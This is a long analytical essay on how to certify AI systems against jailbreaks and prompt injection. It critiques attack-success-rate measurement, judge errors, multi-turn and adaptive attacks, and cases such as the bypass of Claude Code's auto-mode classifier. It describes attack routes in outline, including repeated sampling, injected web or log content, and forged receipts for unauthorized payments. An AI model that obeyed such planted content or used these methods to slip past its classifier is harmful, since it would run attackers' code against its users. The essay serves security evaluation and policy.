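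The guidance is formally a set of recommendations, so a maker can use another approach that meets the statute. The FDA has no numerical pass mark either. In practice, the FDA process differs because a reviewer who can delay the product reads the report. From August 2028, a notified body will often do the same for AI-enabled devices sold in Europe, but no such reviewer will read the report for a recruitment agent.

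### Flexible rules and testable claims

Legislators have good reasons to avoid a fixed limit. A success rate that would be harmless for a CV sorter with a human reviewer could be disastrous for software that controls a power grid. Attacks also change faster than laws. The EU took about eight months to pass the Omnibus, even though it was an urgent amendment. And if the law set a number, every developer would know exactly what to tune for. If the law requires a documented process instead, providers can update it to cover new attacks without a new vote in parliament, and they have to explain choices that a single figure would hide.

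The objection to requiring only "appropriate" security is that nothing could prove a provider wrong. The provider can answer every successful attack by saying that some attacks always succeed and that its measures were proportionate. Herley's complaint about claims that no observation can refute applies here. One attack within the certified level can refute a Common Criteria certificate, but no comparable event would show that a declaration under Article 15 was wrong.

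The AI Act partly answers this objection, because a threshold set in advance under Article 9 is a testable claim. But the provider sets that threshold and, for most high-risk uses, also judges whether the system meets it. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the limit instead. This would solve the first problem, but it would require an authority willing to set a specific limit for each use.

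More modestly, the harmonised standard could require every provider to state its threshold in a fixed form, covering the source of the attacks, what the attacker knew, how many tries the attacker had, how success was judged, and the upper bound on the success rate. Providers could still choose their own limits. Because the technical documentation is confidential, the statement would have to appear in the instructions for use, where a company choosing between two recruitment agents could compare their statements and an outside tester could disprove a false claim.

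## Does the rate measure what it is taken to measure?

Suppose the makers of two recruitment agents report attack success rates of 2% and 6%. We can conclude that the first agent is more resistant only if both tests measured the same thing and did so accurately. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of jailbreak tests often fail one or both of these conditions.

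Certifiers face this problem even when they assess a single product, because they have to compare its rate with a pass mark. If a certifier bases a 5% limit on tests that allow one try per request, and a laboratory then allows 100, a product could fail even though it is no weaker than those that passed.

### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Researchers use such figures to estimate survival among patients in general. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be invalid, however many patients took part.

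An attack success rate is also an estimate of something beyond the test, which the paper calls the *attack success probability*. To define it, a tester must specify:

- which responses count as a success for the attacker
- which goals attackers have, and how common each goal is
- what attackers know, what they can reach and what resources they have
- how several tries at one goal combine into a single result.

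Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, as when both are probabilities of surviving three years. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures the probability it is meant to estimate. Running more trials reduces sampling error but doesn't help meet either condition.

The idea of validity comes from the social sciences, where researchers measure things they can't observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. They first turn the broad idea into a precise definition and then build a test that applies it. Either step can go wrong. If a tester defined an unsafe response as one containing the word "hibiscus", the count of such responses could be perfectly accurate and still have nothing to do with safety.

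Giving every product the same test doesn't guarantee validity, since a developer may have trained one of them on the test questions. Valid tests can also differ, as when a tester comparing toxic speech in English and French uses the same definition of toxic speech but needs different test material for each language.

### Differences that come from the number of tries

In one of the paper's cases, researchers reported that their new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to the model Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established method. The new method collected 392 responses to each request, and an automated scorer picked the most promising one for the judge. The established method collected one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the comparison doesn't show which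 method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. The new method varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. At most settings, about 20% of single responses succeeded. When the researchers instead counted a request as successful if any of 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random. The average chance of success per try had hardly changed, but the successes were spread across more requests.

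Repeating a request can therefore produce a success rate similar to that of a sophisticated attack. The researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat up to 50 times each, with the model's sampling set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Even so, a certifier should check how often plain repetition succeeds before treating a high rate as evidence of a sophisticated attack.

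### Requests that aren't harmful

Another problem was that many of the 160 requests worked without a jailbreak. In the earlier study, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded this way on the first try, depending on the model, and in some categories more than 80% did. One request in the "adult content" category asked how adult websites charge their subscribers, which a model can explain without breaking any reasonable policy.

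Chouldechova and colleagues checked an earlier study's ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests asked only whether the model *could* do something. But the earlier study had cited its success rate of over 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeated OpenAI's explicit ban.

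Harmless requests in an attack test set make a well-behaved product look insecure. They also give developers an incentive to make the model refuse ordinary questions, because doing so lowers the rate.

Comparisons between categories are even less reliable. If the hate speech requests are much harder to refuse than the crime requests, a higher rate for hate speech is weak evidence about the model. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would make sense if testers sampled both sets from real user requests, since the rates would then show which kind of harmful response is more common in practice.

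### How judge errors change the rate

Even with good requests and equal numbers of tries, the judge can create a difference that doesn't exist. On average,

measured rate = (share of real successes flagged × true rate) + (share of failures flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. It therefore undercounts successes on the first system and overcounts them on the second.

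Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. In one published test, the attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a judge that applied fixed rules. When a language model judged the attacks, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for the judge used by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. The judge, a language model, scores each response on how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of the harmful content on a checklist it contains. A response must pass all three checks to count as a success. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. Compared with their labels, the judge counted 8 of 354 failed attempts as successes (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 real successes (23.6%).

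A judge with these error rates flags 76.4% of successes and 2.3% of failures, a difference of 74.1 percentage points. The formula above can then be rearranged to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − 0.023) / 0.741

| Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | Below zero |
| 3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 37.4% |
| 60% | 77.9% |

The measured rate is too high below about 9%, because of false alarms, and too low above that, because of missed successes. An impossible result, as in the first row, suggests that the judge raised fewer false alarms in this test than in the validation sample, or that the tester was lucky.

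The correction is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. A measured attack success rate of 3% would correct to 2.5% at the lower end of that interval and to less than zero at the upper end, so a certifier with a 1% limit couldn't tell whether the product had passed.

Missed successes affect FAR.AI's own results too. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. At the average error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to be recorded as working on 75%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their testing may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted.

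### Why the correction may not work for another test

The judge's error rates varied by subject. It missed 11.4% of real successes in cybersecurity but 33.3% in biology, and its false alarm rate was highest for chemical threats, at 7.6%. None of the 200 sampled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real success, so the sample provides no estimate of how often the judge misses successes against such resistant models.

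How FAR.AI chose the other 400 responses matters even more. It took them from two models that were easier to jailbreak, and picked roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged and not flagged. Of the 194 flagged responses, 6 were false alarms. Of the 206 unflagged responses, 58 were real successes. Suppose the judge flagged only 10% of all responses from these models, with the same error rates among flagged and unflagged responses. In 1,000 responses, it would correctly flag about 97 successes and miss about 253, so it would miss 72% of successes instead of 23.6%. Its false alarm rate would be about 0.5%.

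The human labels are uncertain as well, because the red team members weren't experts in biology or chemistry. They rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 labels. Before these changes, the false alarm rate was 2.9% and the miss rate was 28.5%. They didn't recheck responses on which the judge and the first labeller agreed, so any mistakes the two shared remain, and the final error rates may be too low.

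A certifier should therefore ask for the judge to be checked on responses from the actual test. If the judge flags 30 of 1,000 responses, people can review all 30 and remove the false alarms. They should also review a random sample of the other 970, which may contain successes the judge missed.

### Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks

A single-turn attack is one message, while a multi-turn attack spans several and can respond to the model's replies. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models with both kinds of attack. Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models.

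The table shows ten of the models. The other five had multi-turn rates between 12.2% and 13.5%. The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media's coverage of the study.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
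| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Models rank very differently on single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had one of the highest single-turn rates and the lowest multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 had a much lower single-turn rate than Nova 2 Lite but a much higher multi-turn rate, so a buyer's choice between them would depend on which results the buyer saw. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate, so a test report that names the model but not its reasoning setting leaves out important information.

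Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results are a poor guide to resistance against persistent attackers. The table supports this, but it doesn't show how much the extra turns themselves help an attacker. An attacker who is allowed more turns can stop after the first, so extra turns alone shouldn't reduce the success rate. Yet the rates for all three Nova models were 26 to 35 percentage points lower in the multi-turn test. The two tests must therefore have differed in other ways, such as the requests or the style of attack.

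*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks, lists several other possible reasons for a higher rate, including better prompts, better decisions about when to change direction, and more tries. The choice of judge also affects the rate.

Comparing models within one column is more reasonable, but the results still depend on Cisco's choice of prompts, which deliberately included many known to work. The researchers tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would have. They also relied on success labels already in Cisco's data and published no error rates for them. Cisco sells protections that sit outside the model, and it used the results to argue for them. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to have the labels checked independently.

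A certifier should choose between single-turn and multi-turn tests according to the threat model. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can keep talking to it, so multi-turn results are more relevant. An outsider who hides instructions in a CV may get only one message to an AI recruitment agent and never see its reply.

### Weak spots and severity

An average success rate can also hide which attacks succeed. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. One family of attacks, which used forged receipts, succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Across all six families reported, the multi-turn success rate was almost fourteen times the single-turn rate. Without the forged receipts, it was only about twice as high, with 9 successes in about 34,500 single-turn attempts and 18 in about 32,700 multi-turn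 attempts. A developer who saw only the combined figure might try to make the agent more resistant to multi-turn attacks in general, even though checking receipts would stop most of the successful attacks.

Cisco's results show a similar problem. Average success rates for its five multi-turn strategies ranged only from 20% to 30%, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. Conley and Chang recommend publishing a separate rate for each strategy and manually reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

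Dividing the results too finely, however, leaves too few attacks in each group for a precise estimate. Cisco's multi-turn test usually had only five attacks per model in each content category. Even if all five failed, the true success rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Breaking results down by type of attack still doesn't show how much harm each success would do. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) propose judging success by whether an attack defeats the system's purpose. Their example is an assistant that helps a security team sort alerts, and its purpose is to make sure that serious incidents reach a human analyst. An attacker plants text in a web page or log that the assistant will read. The attack succeeds if the assistant then downgrades a serious incident, leaves out important evidence or recommends closing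 the case, but not if it only makes a minor wording error in its summary.

They distinguish three levels of severity:

| Severity | Effect |
|---|---|
| Low | The output is wrong but harmless |
| Medium | The output misleads a user, but the consequences are reversible |
| High | The system takes an unauthorised action, delays an urgent response or causes other serious harm |

Suppose 30 of 1,000 attacks on one assistant succeed, all with low severity, while 5 of 1,000 succeed on another, all with high severity. The second assistant has the lower attack success rate, but most security teams would rather have the first. A score that combined the severity levels would still depend on somebody's judgment of how many low-severity successes are as bad as one high-severity success. Reporting the levels separately is better because the certifier can then set a limit for each.

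The severity of a failure also depends on the system around the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that a frequent failure may matter little if a later check reliably catches it, while a rare one may be unacceptable in a system with a lot of authority. They also allow for results that are neither a clear success nor a clear failure, such as an attack that works only with certain permissions, or one that changes the assistant's behaviour without defeating its purpose. A tester who records only "success" or "failure" loses these distinctions. If no attack works, the tester should report only that the tested scenarios didn't break the system under the stated assumptions.

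### What a test report should state

Allahbakhsh and colleagues set out the minimum evidence that a penetration test of an AI system should provide, including the threat model, the behaviour the attack caused and how reliably it can be repeated. Chouldechova and colleagues add requirements for the test requests and the judge. Drawing on both, a certifier should expect a report to state:

1. The exact product tested, including the model version, system instructions, settings such as reasoning mode, tool permissions and safeguards.
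2. Who the attacker is, what they know and can reach, and how their input gets to the system.
3. What the system must do or prevent, and which behaviour counts as a violation, both decided before the test.
4. Where the goals and attacks came from, how the tester checked that the goals were harmful, and whether the developer had seen any of them.
5. How many tries and turns the attacker had for each goal, and how the tester combined them into one result.
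6. How the system behaved without an attack, and how often simply repeating a request succeeded.
7. Who or what judged success, with error rates from a hand-checked sample of this test, broken down by product and type of attack.
8. The number of attempts and successes for each type of attack and level of severity, with the statistical uncertainty.
9. For each serious success, how the attacker's action led to the harm, how often the attack worked when repeated, and what would fix it.
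10. Where the certifier can find logs of every attempt, in enough detail for another laboratory to judge the responses again and recalculate the rates.

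## Do results carry over to attacks nobody had tried?

Even a complete test report doesn't show how the product will handle attacks invented after the test. Testers usually address this with held-out attacks, which the developer has not seen. Secrecy stops the developer from tuning the product to the test, but the attacks may still closely resemble ones the developer has prepared for. In an August 2026 test, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got a perfect score on held-out attacks. Within three weeks, two researchers had published attacks that usually worked.

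### No successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve actions that need permission. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode from the following week, and supported the change with test results.

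For one of these tests, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. An attempt succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

For attacks from the same source, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, and about 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios were independent.

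The test had several strengths. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, the test defined success in terms of harm to the user, and the announcement gives the number of repeats, which is needed to calculate the second bound. Trajectory Labs also ran the attacks with the safeguards off and tested a competing agent, OpenAI's Codex.

| Agent | Success rate without the automatic check | With it |
|---|---|---|
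| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Almost a fifth of the attacks worked on unguarded Codex, so they weren't weak, but they hardly ever worked on unguarded Claude Code. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it comes to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so this test provides very little evidence of how well it stops attacks.

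Another of Anthropic's tests measured the classifier more directly. The company's vendor showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and 13.6% refused to approve it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, so 11% would have gone through. The zero in the prompt injection test probably came mainly from the models' own resistance to injected instructions. An attacker who got around that resistance would face a classifier known to miss some dangerous commands.

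Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were therefore new to the models tested, as Anthropic points out, but nobody had adapted them to those models or to auto mode. A real attacker can use Claude Code as an ordinary customer and revise an attack until it works.

### Two attacks that worked

The day after the announcement, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step. He asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result and described one kind of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop.

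Contrary evidence appeared within days. On 12 August, *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported 6 successes in 10 attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode. On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026). He wanted to test whether the 0.00% result would hold against an attack designed for Claude Code, and his attack got the product to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts. *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026), in the Russian magazine Хакер, reports that these percentages come from five runs of each of three variants of the attack.

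Five runs can't give a precise rate. A variant that worked four times out of five could have a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, at 95% confidence. But luck doesn't explain the conflict with the earlier test. If each run had a 0.4% chance of success, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million. Even at 4.1%, it would be about one in 1,500.

*0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) argues that both figures are correct. That seems right, because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs' figure is an average over attacks that its testers had optimised for another model. Rehberger's figure is the reliability of one attack after he had finished developing it for this model. It doesn't measure how often attackers will succeed against Claude Code, since researchers seldom publish attacks that fail. The distinction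 is little comfort to a certifier, because an attacker needs only one reliable attack.

Other models in the test were vulnerable too. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working prompt injection against Claude Code in auto mode with several models, including Sonnet 5, which had also scored 0 in 720.

### Was it prompt injection?

Some readers objected that Rehberger's attack was outside the scope of the test. On 30 August, Willison (2026) updated a post about it to agree with a commenter that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions. He called it a "confused environment attack". In Recursing's thread *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* on Hacker News, one reader compared the attack to a trojan, a program that hides malicious code behind a useful function. Another thought it would work just as well with a person approving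 each step.

Rehberger does call the attack indirect prompt injection. In his view, attackers commonly avoid telling the model what to do and instead make the harmful path look like the best way to complete the user's task. But the objection is correct if prompt injection has to involve instructions, as Willison and most testers define it. Trajectory Labs reported on prompt injection, so an attack of another kind can't show that its figure was wrong.

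The objection isn't enough to defend the broader conclusion that auto mode keeps users safe from malicious content. It doesn't apply to veganmosfet's result, which was for an indirect prompt injection, and running an attacker's code can harm a user however researchers classify the attack. The comparison with manual approval supports Anthropic's decision to change the default, since people who click "approve" by habit may do no better. That comparison is irrelevant to a certificate, which has to state which attacks the product withstands, not only that it is safer than the alternative.

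Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, writes that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic does not expect a classifier to catch a determined attack built from steps that each look harmless, and it considers isolation from the rest of the computer and limits on network access to be the real security boundary.

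That position is defensible, and the August announcement warned that auto mode does not eliminate risk. But Anthropic had also used a security measurement to promote the feature. Before Rehberger's post, an employee had written that layered defences could reduce prompt injection from unseen attacks to approximately zero. A buyer who read only that statement would have expected much more than a best-effort classifier. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

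A certificate would have had to settle in advance what the product promised. The wording determines whether Rehberger's result would have counted against it:

| Possible claim for Claude Code in auto mode | Would his result refute it? |
|---|---|
| No attack in a named set of 72 scenarios succeeded in ten tries | No |
| It resists indirect prompt injection | Disputed, because it depends on the definition |
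| Content from the web cannot cause it to run an attacker's code | Yes |

The maker can safely make the claim in the first row, but it is nearly useless to the buyer. Most buyers want to know whether the claim in the last row is true, but no certifier could have supported it with the Trajectory Labs result. Even a test that defines success by the harm done, as this one did, may try only one kind of route to that harm.

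### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The reversal was not unusual. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with a fixed list of known attacks or with general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence.

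For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and adapted it. The methods included training a model to write attacks and running an automated search that repeatedly revised the most promising ones. The researchers checked every success by hand to make sure the attack had not merely fooled the judge.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate under adaptive attack |
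|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, and every case tested for the other |

Attacks on MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, succeeded 2% of the time on a standard benchmark, but the search succeeded 96% of the time on the same kind of tasks. Two of the defences that add instructions had let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks. Against MELON, a hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker knew its full design. A certifier who relies on the 76% figure is also assuming that the design will stay secret.

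People were even better than the software at finding attacks. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted if any one of them solved it. Even so, a laboratory that runs only automated attacks could pass products that the public would break.

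Nasr and colleagues conclude that a low rate on a fixed set of attacks gives "a false sense of security", and that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort each defence added, so their results don't show that every defence fails against every attacker. The results do show that a fixed test can't distinguish a defence that also works against new attacks from one that works only against the attacks in the test.

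### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

Developers often run automated attackers against a model, keep all the attacks that work, and retrain the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated attacker that finds more successful attacks leads to a better defence.

The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against a small model called Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained copies of the model on each set of attacks and did the same with a second model, Llama-8B. They tested all the copies on 40 different tasks, using three attacks not used in the training. The table gives the highest success rate among the three.

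| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, copying correct behaviour | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct behaviour | 15.0% | 12.5% |

PISmith's larger collections produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But with 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 points, and only the first row has a gap of more than two tasks. For Llama-8B, the collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it only weakly supports the claim that larger collections make defences worse.

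He and colleagues think this happened because the tools kept finding the same few strategies, worded differently. Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could earn this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences.

To test the explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, then grouped the descriptions into a smaller set of basic strategies. Another model rated how well those strategies explained a set of unseen attacks, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If the tools had kept discovering new strategies, the score should have risen as their collections grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two rounds.

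This suggests that most of the later attacks were rewordings, although nobody counted how many were. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that the researchers have not checked the automated ratings against human judgement and don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defences.

Repetition also weakens the evidence from a test in which every attack fails. Suppose a laboratory tries 7,000 different attacks on a product and all of them fail. If the attacks were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.04%. If they were all versions of 20 strategies, the laboratory would have only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of strategies that work would be about 14%. Even the 14% bound assumes that the 20 are a random sample of the strategies attackers might use, and nobody has a list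 of those strategies to sample from.

### Evidence that hardening carries over

Developers may still be able to block attacks they have not seen before. Anthropic's announcement describes a small experiment that tested this directly. Over two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode's classifier would miss. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public.

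Apollo repeated the test with a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. In that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

If the earlier classifier missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks, the improved one would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 that the earlier one had caught, so the total missed would fall to about 78. If Anthropic had only taught the classifier to recognise the attacks Apollo shared, it would have improved little or not at all on the others. The gain probably carried over because the extra information was useful for judging many kinds of action.

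The experiment is strong evidence that results carry over to new attacks when they come from the same tester's methods. The same organisation produced both sets of attacks for the same pilot, so they probably had a lot in common. The classifier still missed 7% of attacks, although Anthropic rightly warns that these attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses and that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

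*PIPETTE* offers evidence that results carry over to different attack methods. The system that He and colleagues built gives its automated attacker an extra reward for a successful attack that the strategies found so far don't explain. Its collection scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the scale where RL-Hammer stalled at 0.20 and 0.35. The researchers then trained models on these more varied attacks, using a method that also teaches the models to check whether each action serves the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Two adaptive attackers, each with about 250 tries per task, succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 test tasks across three models.

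The test was demanding in one respect, because the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B. The trained version also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%), so its security did not come from refusing tasks. But the adaptive attackers used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and 0 successes on 40 tasks only puts an upper bound of about 7% on the attack success rate. The developers of the defence also ran the tests themselves, as the developers of most of the 12 broken defences had. An outside team with a stronger attacker might get a very different result.

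The Trajectory Labs test is evidence that results carry over to new attacks. Anthropic's models, with no safeguards running, resisted almost all of 72 scenarios that the company had never seen, while another leading model failed on almost a fifth of attempts. Whatever Anthropic did in training worked on attacks beyond those it trained on, though not on all of them.

### Two years of review and 60 hours of attack

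New kinds of attacker can overturn a security judgement even in cryptography, where public review is far more mature than AI testing. HAWK is a method for signing digital documents so that recipients can check who sent them, and it was designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers submitted it to a competition that NIST began in 2022 to choose new signature standards. Anyone could look for flaws in the public design, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

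In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. A researcher who did not specialize in the relevant kind of cryptography occasionally guided the model. Leiden University, which helped develop HAWK, confirmed the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

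For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would need to double the key size to restore the original security, which would remove much of its appeal. No product used HAWK, so the attack harmed nobody.

Mathematicians had already shown that such an attack would be possible if HAWK had a particular hidden property, but they had not established whether anyone could find it. The reviewers had therefore considered the danger but left this difficult question open, and a new kind of researcher answered it. A certifier who approved HAWK in June 2026 would have had a reasonable case based on the best attacks then known.

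Surviving review is still some evidence of security. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, but full AES remains unbroken after more than two decades of study. AES has received more scrutiny than almost any other cipher, and two years gives reviewers much less time to find flaws. Few AI products get even two years of outside review before their developers replace the model. They also lack HAWK's margin for error, because an AI developer can't restore a known level of resistance by doubling a key.

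### Which kinds of novelty a held-out test covers

An attack can be new in several ways, and keeping the test secret from the developer deals with only some of them.

| What is new about the attack | Does an ordinary held-out test cover it? | What a certifier could add |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | Yes | Nothing, beyond replacing the attacks regularly |
| The task the agent is doing | Yes, if the test tasks resemble real use | Tasks drawn from the product's intended customers |
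| The strategy | Only strategies the testers thought of | Several teams with different methods |
| The way it exploits this particular defence | No | Testers who know the design and can revise their attacks |
| The type of attack | No, if the test includes only one type | Freedom to cause the stated harm by any route |
| The attacker's abilities | No | Retesting when stronger attack tools appear |

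A laboratory can measure how well hardening carries over to new strategies by withholding some strategies entirely from the developer. Suppose it has attacks based on ten strategies and gives the developer examples of eight. Before hardening, attacks based on each strategy succeed 20% of the time. Afterwards, new attacks succeed 1% of the time if they use the eight shared strategies and 12% if they use the two withheld ones. An ordinary held-out test would use new examples of the shared strategies, so it would yield only the 1% figure. The 12% is a better guide to how often a new strategy might succeed, though two strategies are too few for a precise estimate. The laboratory could repeat the exercise with a different pair withheld, but the developer would have to start from the original product each time.

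Claude Code needed a different addition to its testing, because the successful attackers targeted the product itself. Trajectory Labs could have had a few weeks to attack auto mode as any customer could, with a reward for making it run an attacker's code by any means. This might not have uncovered Rehberger's attack, but it would have tested the product itself. It would also have produced either a specific working attack or a record of what skilled people had tried without success, which is more useful than a percentage.

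No design can cover abilities that attackers don't yet have. Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK depended on a model that did not exist when the expert review began. A certifier can retest products whenever attackers gain access to a much stronger model, instead of waiting for the certificate to expire. At the pace of releases in 2026, that would mean retesting several times a year.

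## Is the cost of an attack a better measure than its success rate?

None of the 720 test attacks on Claude Code succeeded, but that result doesn't measure how much work it would take to find one that does. Some researchers propose measuring that work in money, hours or computing power. A buyer could then compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker stands to gain. If an AI assistant can pay out at most $200, few criminals would spend $5,000 on an attack that works only once.

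### Effort in place of time

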